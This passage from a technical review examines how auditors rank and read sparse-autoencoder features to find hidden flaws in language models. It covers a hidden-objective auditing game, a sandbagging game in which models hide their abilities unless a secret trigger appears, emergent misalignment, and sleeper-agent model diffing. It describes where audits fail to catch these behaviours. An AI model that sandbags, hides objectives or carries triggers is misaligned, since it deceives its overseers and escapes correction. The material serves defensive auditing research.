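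A search using Team 1's sentence as the query ranked the first planted document 20th. Team 1 had read almost 200 features to get to the same point. A search using Team 2's list of odd habits ranked a planted document first, as did a search for "Always writing numbers with decimal places". For "Recommending popular movies", the first planted document ranked 32nd.

Even a keyword search could work if the auditor guessed the right words. Half of the texts containing "AI model" came from the planted documents, as did one in seven of those containing "reward hack". For searches that combined "movie" with "recommend", or "poem" with "meta", fewer than one in 400 of the matching texts were from the planted documents.

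These results suggest that Team 1's feature may only have matched one text about AI misbehaviour with others on the same subject, and that auditors should try a search that takes few resources before they train an SAE.

The researchers replied that features work in cases where search fails. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the chocolate omelette recipe as its example. Searching with the recipe returns other recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some for reward model biases, one of which ranks 18th by summed strength in the table above. Semantic search also has no equivalent of the filter at the opening marker, since the marker has no subject to search for. An auditor can also test whether the biases cause the behaviour by steering with a feature, but not by finding a similar document.

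The reply is sound but covers fewer cases than it first appears to. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette can search with their own description of the problem instead of the recipe, and such searches often worked. Marks and colleagues accept that a team could plausibly have won by noticing a few odd habits and searching for descriptions of them. Features have a clearer advantage when the auditor has a suspicious answer but has not spotted what is wrong with it. All the evidence for that advantage comes from tests by people who knew the solution, and the researchers said they would need more blind games to establish whether SAEs help in practice.

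### What made the game easier than a real audit

The planted documents stated the model's secret outright. The researchers thought this probably made the relevant features easier to find, because it made the biases a more prominent concept in the model. Auditors could also read about the flaw directly in the features' top texts. An accidental flaw may come from thousands of unremarkable examples that never describe it, which would make the top texts much harder to interpret. The planted documents were also next to one another in the data, so an auditor who found one immediately had several.

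The auditors also knew that the model had a defect. They were never given a sound model, so they could not lose the game by raising a false alarm over one. A company auditing an ordinary model has to decide how much to worry about a suspicious feature when the model may have no defect.

With only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, chance could account for much of the difference between them. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. The game does show that a person can find a relevant feature among a very large number by reading a few hundred or fewer, but not how often that would happen.

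### The sandbagging game, where auditors skipped the features

A second game did include sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested ways to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two, codenamed Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were sound, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

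A team of three or four auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one correctly. They had cleared Cedar, which was sandbagging, and accused all three models that were not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

The auditors did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The five models came from four different original models, and an SAE is useful only for the model it was trained on and close relatives of that model. Taylor and Bloom, two members of the project, recall in *auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the auditors were already rushing to prepare their other methods before the game began. In a short audit, the work of training SAEs can therefore prevent auditors from reading features at all, before they have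 to choose which ones to examine.

After the game, researchers who knew the answers tried the method on Cedar and Oak. Both models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, so the team could use Goodfire's public dictionary of 65,536 features. They ran the models on 100 ordinary requests and on transcripts from the tests. They ranked the features by average strength and by how often each was among the ten strongest, then read the pages for the features near the top.

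Some of the labels looked suspicious. On the ordinary requests, a feature labelled as explaining a programming error was in Cedar's top ten all 100 times. Oak's top ten included a feature labelled as careful hedging 99 times and one labelled as rejecting the user's request 60 times, although the requests were harmless. The original Llama model's most frequent feature was labelled as step-by-step reasoning.

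But these lists were hard to interpret. Cedar's second most frequent feature had a label about Indonesian and Malay grammar. The original Llama model was not sandbagging and had not refused any request, but its strongest feature on the test transcripts was labelled as explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request. An auditor who saw that feature at the top of the list could easily have wrongly accused the model of sandbagging.

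The researchers searched for labels related to mistakes and found another promising feature, whose label described the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. In Cedar, it was more active on the tests than on ordinary requests, and this difference was larger than in the original model. But it was not among the top features, so an auditor who read only those would have missed it. Its activity was also only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming on each test. The clearest evidence came from comparisons with versions of the model that the auditors did not have.

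Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" over how much SAEs would have helped. Taylor and Bloom said the analysis was fairly quick and left perhaps too much room for personal interpretation, though they thought a longer investigation might make SAEs look more useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a brief public summary, is more positive than the paper, describing SAEs as useful for identifying sandbagging but fragile and easily confused. Nobody examined the features of the three sound models, so the experiment cannot show how often the method would have led to false accusations.

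The sandbagging game differed from Anthropic's partly in the question auditors had to answer. Anthropic's auditors needed one good lead, which they could then confirm in the training data. The sandbagging auditors had no training data and had to decide whether an ambiguous set of features was evidence of a fault, which reading more pages would not necessarily have settled.

### The difficulty of running games with people

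*AuditBench* notes that blind auditing games depend on people being available, and that nobody can repeat a game after learning the answer. Taylor and Bloom found it burdensome to split their own staff into teams that could not share information. In future, they would prefer to recruit outsiders for one side and to have several auditing teams instead of one.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) adapts the format by having auditors look for deliberate sabotage in records of research projects instead of in a model's features. Many recent games measure how much a tool helps an AI agent, which can start fresh on the same model as often as the researchers like. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this approach, but cautions that the results can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether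 they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

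## Choosing the order in which features are read

An auditor with time to read 500 pages sees only the first 500 features the software lists. In the game with the hidden objective, the highest-ranked relevant feature came anywhere from third to below 100th, depending on the text and the ranking rule. Researchers use five main kinds of rule, which require different evidence and miss different features.

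### Five ranking rules

In the table, $f_i(x_t)$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. $\bar f_i(M)$ is feature $i$'s average value when model $M$ processes a fixed set of prompts. $B$ is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour, and $e$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Attribution also uses the model's average activations $\mu$ and a gradient $g_t$, which measures how the loss on an answer responds to small changes in the activations.

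| Ranking rule | Score for feature $i$ | What the auditor needs | What the rule can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on chosen text | $\sum_t f_i(x_t)$ | Text likely to involve the flaw | Features that matter but are weakly active |
| Change between two models | $\bar f_i(M_{\mathrm{new}}) - \bar f_i(M_{\mathrm{old}})$ | A comparable model without the flaw | Features that became less active, and flaws both models share |
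| Attribution | $-(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \mu) \cdot d_i\big)$ | Examples of the misbehaviour, and gradients | Features whose effect is far from a straight line |
| Steering effect | $B_{\mathrm{steered}} - B_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$ | A way to grade answers, and a lot of computing | Features that work only in combination |
| Link to errors | $\mathrm{corr}(f_i, e)$ | Many graded answers | The difference between causes and symptoms |

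Activation is the score that takes the least compute, because a single run of the model gives it for every feature. But a strongly active feature may have little influence on the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares 20 SAEs of four designs. In three of the designs, features that were active on more tokens were less likely to affect the output, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, which keeps only the $k$ largest values, the correlation was +0.74, which the researchers attribute to the design itself. How well an activation ranking finds influential features therefore depends partly on the SAE.

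### OpenAI's funnel from 2.1 million features to ten

In June 2025 Wang and colleagues combined two of these rules to search GPT-4o's 2.1 million features. They had fine-tuned the model on bad advice about narrow subjects such as car maintenance, and wanted to know which features then made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts likely to bring out malicious answers. They averaged each feature's value over the tokens, subtracted the original model's average from each misaligned model's, and averaged the nine differences. The 1,000 features with the largest increases, about 0.05% of the dictionary, went on to the next stage.

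The researchers then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features. At every token, they added the feature's direction to the activations, scaled to 0.4 times the activations' typical size. A language model graded the answers. For each of the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, the researchers tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then read the texts that activated the ten of these features with the strongest effects.

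The stages are ordered by how much computation each one needs. Comparing activations takes one set of runs for the whole dictionary. Steering with a single feature takes at least 44 new answers, so testing all 2.1 million features would take more than 92 million answers.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead of the 44 prompts. An auditor could do this without knowing what the misbehaviour was. The table lists the ten features, starting with the one that steered the model most strongly.

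| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Deliberately bad advice, given sarcastically | 89 | 73 |
| Satirical tone in reported speech | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| The opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fan fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Other stories and narration | 401 | 573 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
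| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

A person reading down the list of increases without steering would need to read 573 pages to reach all ten features, which would take about nine and a half hours at a minute per page. Steering cut that to ten pages, but only because the researchers already had a grader that could recognise the misbehaviour. The ranks on the fine-tuning data are more encouraging for an auditor without a grader, because the four strongest features were within the first 73 pages. But that data consisted entirely of bad advice or insecure code, so the change in the model was unusually concentrated.

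The first stage also limits everything after it, because nobody steered with the other 2,099,000 features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a similar process to find features involved in refusing requests, first selecting 300 by activation and then testing their effect on the output. For one Llama model, all 300 passed the test, so activation alone determined the list.

### Features that became less active

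A list sorted by increase in activity puts the features that became less active at the bottom. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the bottom 1,000 features on the same list. The researcher raised each feature's activity in the misaligned models to see whether the models would recover.

Raising the last of the 2.1 million features worked best. It brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas the other features that reduced misalignment increased incoherence. The texts that activated this feature most were explanatory and instructional, in a tone much like ChatGPT's. It was also the most active feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turns, the position Marks and colleagues used for their filter. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature. Several of the other nine strongest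 features concerned giving advice or answering questions.

The steering stage could also have hidden these features. Raising many of them could restore a misaligned model, but lowering them did little to corrupt the original model. A filter that keeps only features able to cause the misbehaviour in the original model would discard them, even though their loss seems to be part of what went wrong.

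Sorting by the size of the change, regardless of direction, would bring features with large decreases to the top. But with a fixed inspection budget, the auditor could then read fewer of the features that increased.

### Deriving attribution

A large change in a feature's activation also does not show that the feature caused anything, and measuring the change requires a second model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems by using attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer the model gave.

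Take a prompt and a bad answer $C$. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives $C$, so a lower loss means a more likely answer. Let $z = x_t \cdot d_i$ measure how far the activations at token $t$ point along feature $i$'s direction, and let $\bar z = \mu \cdot d_i$ be the average of that quantity over many prompts. Replacing $z$ with its average changes the loss by

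$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\bar z) - L(z)$$

If the result is positive, the bad answer has become less likely, so the feature had been contributing to it.

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for each of about two million features. The approximation treats the loss as a straight line between $z$ and $\bar z$:

$$L(\bar z) \approx L(z) + \frac{dL}{dz}\,(\bar z - z)$$

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to all the activations at token $t$. The slope along the feature's direction is then $g_t \cdot d_i$, which gives

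$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \mu) \cdot d_i\big)$$

One backward pass, the calculation used to train a network, gives $g_t$, and each feature then needs only a little multiplication. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the scores for a good answer to the same prompt, which removes much of what the two answers have in common. They then averaged the results over many pairs of answers.

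The estimate is poor where the loss curves sharply. If the gradient is nearly flat at the current activation but steep a short distance away, the formula gives a feature that matters a score close to zero. The researchers also left out the SAE's encoder for simplicity and used only each feature's direction, so a feature can have a score even where the SAE gives it a value of zero.

### A worked example with three features

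Suppose three features have the following activation gaps and loss gradients. The example uses the same gap for both rules, although in practice the change rule uses the gap between two models' activations, while attribution uses the gap between one model's current activation and its average.

| Feature | Activation gap | Loss gradient | Attribution | Rank by activation increase | Rank by attribution |
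|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 3 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −2.0 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 |

For feature A, the calculation is $-(-0.01)(4.0) = 0.04$. Feature A is far more active than usual, but the bad answer barely depends on it. Feature C is less active than usual, and since its gradient is positive, raising it would make the bad answer less likely. Its low activity contributes more to the bad answer than the activity of either other feature. The two rules rank the features in opposite orders, so an auditor with time to read only one feature's page would read A's under one rule and C's under the other.

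Sorting by the absolute size of the gap would raise C only to second place. Sorting by how much a small increase in each feature would promote the bad answer would give another order, with B first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that a gradient used alone finds features that could produce an answer, including inactive ones, while attribution is meant to find the features that did produce it.

### Two case studies

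Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with activation change on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs from it.

For each misaligned model, the researchers selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers, and another 100 whose activation differed most between that model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each of these features, lowering it in the misaligned model or raising it in the aligned one.

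In both studies, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the misbehaviour, and the average change was larger. The feature with the highest attribution in both studies responded to heated political argument, and the researchers called it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature on either list.

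Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because it estimates a feature's effect on the output, and steering measures a similar effect. The researchers said the result was not surprising. The result supports attribution as a way to choose candidates for steering that takes little compute, but no person read either list in a blind test.

### Why correlations do not give effects

Other experiments support the use of gradients. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four pairs of models and SAEs. When this had an effect, gradients correctly predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between a feature's activity and the model's output were correct in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. This may be because the fit used only the last token and so predicted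 no effect for features that were inactive there.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often a top-ranked feature has less effect than a lower-ranked one.

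They also proved a general limit on correlations computed from prompts. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the combinations of activations they produce, but steering can push the activations in a direction that none of the prompts covered. Two models could therefore respond identically to every prompt but differently to the steering, and these correlations could not distinguish them. Gradients can distinguish them because they are computed from the model itself.

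Gradients are less dependable for tracing how one feature affects another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports experiments on SAEs that keep only the largest values at each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, switching off a feature in an earlier layer changed which later features were active, although standard attribution graphs assume this selection stays the same. Reducing the feature by only a tenth still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

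### Reading only what changed

Comparing models can shorten an audit as well as set its order. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this method, called model diffing, to a programmer reviewing an update by reading the 50 changed lines instead of the million unchanged ones. Auditors who have already examined one version of a model can concentrate on the features that differ in the next.

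In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for an ordinary model. They then introduced the sleeper agent and the data used to train it, one at a time and in both orders, training the dictionary further after each step. Each feature kept its index number, so they could measure how far its direction had turned. In one test, 169 features turned sharply both when the model was introduced last and when the data was introduced last.

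A person could read 169 pages in under three hours. To see how many were relevant, the researchers asked Claude to flag features whose top texts concerned the planted behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of 500 random ones. In two tests with models trained to write insecure code, it flagged 17% and 8% of the selected features, again compared with 4% of random ones.

In a control experiment that used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model, Claude still flagged 17% of the selected features and 3% of the random ones. Most of the flagged features responded only to single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method rarely misses relevant features but gives many false positives, which steering has to rule out.

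Their experiments also exposed a weakness in scoring features one at a time. Holding the main trigger feature at zero did not stop the sleeper agent from misbehaving, but holding 10 to 200 similar features at zero did. A rule that ranks features by the effect of removing each one alone could score all of them low.

### Comparing models with different designs

Two unrelated models do not share a dictionary, so researchers train a crosscoder, a version of an SAE that learns one set of features for both models at once. Each feature has a direction in model A and another in model B. The usual ranking compares their lengths:

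$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A's activations, and a score near 0.5 means both models use it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature reduces the training error more if it helps with both models. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average score of only 0.89. Their alternative reserves some of the dictionary's features for each model and prevents them from reconstructing the other model's activations.

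On artificial data with known answers, this version recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken think that is worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. That is reasonable while someone can still check the flagged features. According to Anthropic, one comparison can produce thousands of them, few of which represent meaningful risks. At a minute each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check a thousand.

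The method found some politically important differences. A Qwen-specific feature that controlled censorship and pro-government statements about China appeared in all five repetitions of the experiment, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Raising the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

### Comparing answers without features

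A language model can also compare two models by reading their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this against an SAE-based method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Both methods used answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group. The SAE method passed the answers through a separate "reader" model and selected the features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

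A language model then judged the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. The two methods performed about equally well on how often a difference appeared, how reliably it identified the right model, and how interesting it was. The simpler method described behaviour in more general terms. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported greater use of tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the simpler method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

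Neither method discovered that a version of Gemma had been trained to assume its user was female. The assumption almost never appeared in the answers to these prompts, so there was little for either method to find. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

The SAE in this comparison processed only the finished answers, not the activations of the models under study, so the results do not show that reading answers can replace the kind of comparison Wang and colleagues made. They still show that an auditor should compare answers first, because that takes far less work, and then use features to look for differences that are not visible in the answers.

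### Very large activations at the top of the list

Some rankings put unhelpful features first. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these values caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers studied.

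An SAE has to rebuild this direction, and can do so with many different combinations of features. Which combination it learns depends on the random numbers that start its training. Parts of these features cancel one another out, so removing one upsets the balance and damages the model's predictions. A common importance score measures exactly that damage:

$$I_i = L(\text{reconstruction without feature } i) - L(\text{full reconstruction})$$

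The affected features made up only about 1% of live features, but they filled most of the top 50 in the worst-affected models. About 47 of those 50 had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An auditor who read the pages for those top 50 features would probably learn more about one training run of the SAE than about the model.

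The problem depends on the model. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. For affected models, Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the result. Doing so raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking had a similar effect without retraining.

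### Features that predict errors without causing them

Auditors could rank features by how strongly they are associated with wrong answers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Gemma 3 models, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. For each question, the researchers measured the model's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. They ranked features by how well each feature's activity predicted errors, small margins and uncertainty.

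A feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter A when A is often wrong. The researchers therefore reworded the prompts and rearranged the answers, and measured how much each feature depended on the answer's letter, the wording, the order and the subject. They excluded features that scored above the 80th percentile on any of these measures.

For the rest, they calculated whether the feature's direction favoured the right answer or the wrong one:

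$$C_i = A_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\mathrm{right}} - u_{\mathrm{wrong}})$$

Here $A_i$ is the feature's highest value in the chosen part of the text, and $u$ is the direction that raises the score of a given answer letter. A feature can be active on almost every wrong answer and still have a $C_i$ near zero. Such a feature may predict errors without directly promoting them.

Changing the selected features within the question or the options moved the margin more and corrected more answers than changing random active features did. But corrections were rare, and the same change could help under one wording and hurt under another. The features may have tracked competition between plausible answers instead of causing mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also applied their checks to an existing method for finding features linked to false statements, and 95.5% of its features failed.

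A link to errors can still tell an auditor which transcripts deserve attention. It is weak evidence about which feature is responsible.

### Chance findings among thousands of tests

Testing every feature in a dictionary for correlation with a behaviour produces some impressive correlations by chance. If none of 32,768 features had any connection with the behaviour, a test with the usual 5% threshold would flag about 1,640 of them. With 2.1 million features, even a 0.1% threshold would flag 2,100, far more than a person could read in an audit.

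An auditor can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false finding unlikely but discards many real ones. False-discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings on the final list, which is close to what an auditor wants to know before starting to read.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a version that uses knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the behaviour. A statistical model receives the real features and their knockoffs together and gives each a weight $\beta$. The score is

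$$W_i = \lvert \beta_i \rvert - \lvert \tilde\beta_i \rvert$$

where $\tilde\beta_i$ is the knockoff's weight. If a feature has no real connection with the behaviour, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative scores therefore indicates how many of the very positive ones are due to chance. The method keeps features with scores of at least $t$, choosing the smallest $t$ for which

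$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_i \le -t\}}{\max(1, \#\{W_i \ge t\})} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, on average at most about a tenth of the selected features should be false findings. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of a small model, Pythia 70M, for a link to whether film reviews were positive, and kept 129, of which up to about 13 could be expected to be false.

The 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, so the test excluded the other 98%. This reduction was necessary because the method needed more texts than features to estimate the correlations. The method also used a Gaussian approximation to feature values, which are mostly zero in an SAE, so the guarantee is only as good as that approximation. Enkhbayar describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but some could have real connections too weak for the test to detect. False-discovery control also cannot establish whether a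 feature causes the behaviour.

A simpler safeguard is to rank features on one set of prompts and check the top-ranked ones on another. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on a separate 1,755.

### Comparing a ranking with a random order

Testing whether a ranking helps requires comparing its top features with randomly chosen ones, since an auditor might find just as much of interest by reading at random. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with models that control robots. They ranked features by three separate rules: average activity during a task, average activity near key moments such as gripping an object, and how sharply activity changed at those moments. As a baseline, they drew random live features that none of the rules had selected.

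They switched off three or five features from each list, one at a time, and measured how often the robot still completed its task in simulation. The table gives the average change in completion rate, in percentage points.

| Model and part | Best ranking rule | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision and language part, four layers | −1.0 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
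| π0.5, action part, four layers | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by change at key moments clearly beat a random choice, while the two rules based on average activity reduced success by only 4.2 and 4.5 points. In the vision and language part of π0.5, no rule did much better than chance. Without the random baseline, a researcher might have mistaken a drop of two or three points there for a finding. The size of the effect alone is not enough to judge a ranking, because switching off a random feature in one layer of π0.5's action part reduced success by 23.4 points, more than the best ranking did in OpenVLA.

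Random features were occasionally useful. Amplifying one made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 trials. The best feature from the rankings added 7.2 centimetres on a similar task.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found a related weakness in rankings used for steering language models. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random 50 from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of the mixed sets steered the model better than the original top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave one part of a concept near the top of the list and another far down. Adding features with directions similar to those of the top-ranked features improved steering, though often only slightly. An auditor could likewise open the nearest neighbours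 of any promising feature, as Team 2 did in the auditing game.

Random features drawn from the whole dictionary can be an unfair baseline, because they may be dead or inactive on the text in question, which would make almost any ranking look good. Jin and colleagues drew only from live features, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues only from features active on their test questions. A single random draw can also score well by chance, so *Worse than Random* (2026), a study of feature selection in machine learning generally, averages the results of 100 draws. Scoring that many is practical for software but not for people.

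In an audit with human readers, the best arrangement is probably to mix random active features into the ranked list without telling the reader which are which. If one page in ten were random, a budget of 500 pages would include 50 random ones, which would take about 50 minutes to read. If the reader marked 12% of both the ranked and the random pages as suspicious, there would be no sign that the ranking had helped, and the reader might just be finding ordinary features suspicious.

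## What people make of a feature once they open it

A good ranking can show an auditor a relevant feature, but the auditor still has to recognise it. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people interpret features, mostly in small studies of new tools. The labels in these studies were often vague or wrong, and the example texts could make a feature look more coherent than it was.

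### Who decides which features to open

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, let people choose what to examine. They built SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort text into categories, and tested it with five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring a model that classifies news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary had 6,144 features.

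SAEfarer lists features in a table. Users can rank them by choosing a predicted topic and a true topic, and the software calculates what share of the articles that activate each feature have that combination. For example, choosing "business" as the predicted topic and "science and technology" as the true topic puts the features most closely tied to that mistake at the top. Users can also rank features by how often the model is wrong on the articles that activate them.

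The students found these rankings helpful, though some had trouble working out how to sort by error rate. Kerrigan and colleagues don't report which rankings each student used or which features they opened, but their suggestion to look for features linked to the sports label and to mistakes probably influenced the choices. The students gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but nobody scored the students' conclusions about the model. Most students wanted to start from a piece of text and see every feature active on it, which is how both SAE teams reached the answer in the game with the hidden objective.

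*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets people search by concept through about 426,000 features across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The user types a concept, and the software compares it with the features' machine-written labels, suggests a layer and highlights the closest matches on a map. Twelve computer science students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and check one for a concept of their own. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, depending on the question, but Li and colleagues did not report how many students found a suitable feature. The search also depends on the labels, so a search for "deception" could easily miss a deception feature whose label mentions only spy novels.

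DECODE, a tool that Kim and colleagues tested on three researchers, suggested the order in which to review cases. It began with a small set of typical cases and trained a classifier on the researcher's judgements. It then suggested the cases the classifier was least sure about, and finally those where the classifier was confident but two others disagreed with it. That order suits training a classifier, but an auditor would want to see first the features most likely to reveal a flaw.

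In two other studies, the researchers chose the features. *Semantic Regexes* includes a survey on how a label's format affects readers. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether labels help people predict when a feature will be active.

| Study | Participants | Task | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students | Explore a news classifier | 30 minutes | Usability score of 79 out of 100 |
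| Li and colleagues | 12 students | Find features for two concepts | 40 minutes | Average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 interpretability researchers | Judge features and their labels | About 2 hours | Moderate agreement with a slower review |
| *Semantic Regexes* | 24 AI experts | Write texts that fit a label | About 10 minutes | Structured labels did as well or better for 9 of 12 features |
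| He and colleagues | 3 annotators | Pick the text that activates a feature | Not reported | 62% correct with default labels, 87% with the best |

### How much a label tells the reader

In the test by He and colleagues, three annotators saw a feature's label and two texts with similar meanings, and had to say which text strongly activated the feature and which did not activate it at all. Each annotator did this for 50 features without knowing which method had produced the label. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. With Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, the annotators averaged 31.

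Suppose people always choose correctly when a label is informative and guess when it is not. A score of 31 would then mean that only 12 of the 50 labels were informative. The best labels in the study averaged 43.67, which would mean that about 37 of the 50 were informative.

Labels score better on easier tests. In *Semantic Regexes*, a language model used plain-language labels to separate passages that activate a feature from random ones, with an average accuracy of 77% to 86%. A label such as "programming" is enough to tell computer code from a recipe, but not to tell one kind of code from another. Auditors often face a task closer to the harder test, since they must decide which of several plausible concepts activated a feature.

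He and colleagues also had a language model write ten sentences from each feature's label, then ran the sentences through the model that the feature came from. A sentence counted as a success if it raised the feature above half its recorded maximum. They tested 300 features at each of six layers, two in each of three models.

| Who wrote the label | Correct human choices out of 50 | Successful sentences, range across six layers |
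|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 31.0 | 16–38% |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 | 19–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 19–56% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 | 27–58% |

Stronger models wrote better labels, but even the best ones failed on at least 42% of sentences. SAEExplainer is a language model that writes a label for a feature given its direction. Its training rewarded labels that led to text that activated the feature, so the sentence test favours it. The human test is better evidence that its labels are clearer to readers.

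### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

One feature of Gemma 2 9B responds to the programming language Dart, particularly its core library. The feature's default label described "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about a web page, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature. GPT-5 made a different kind of mistake with a Llama feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles. It described the feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", which include "hates" but also thousands of verbs that do not activate it.

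Broad labels also make unrelated features look alike. He and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 2,000 Llama features and selected the 10% whose directions were furthest apart. For 15.9% of these pairs, the default labels were among the most similar 10%. If labels were unrelated to directions, the figure would be 10%, so the default labels did worse than chance at distinguishing dissimilar features. SAEExplainer's figure was 3.7%. An auditor skimming default labels could dismiss a feature as a duplicate of a largely unrelated one.

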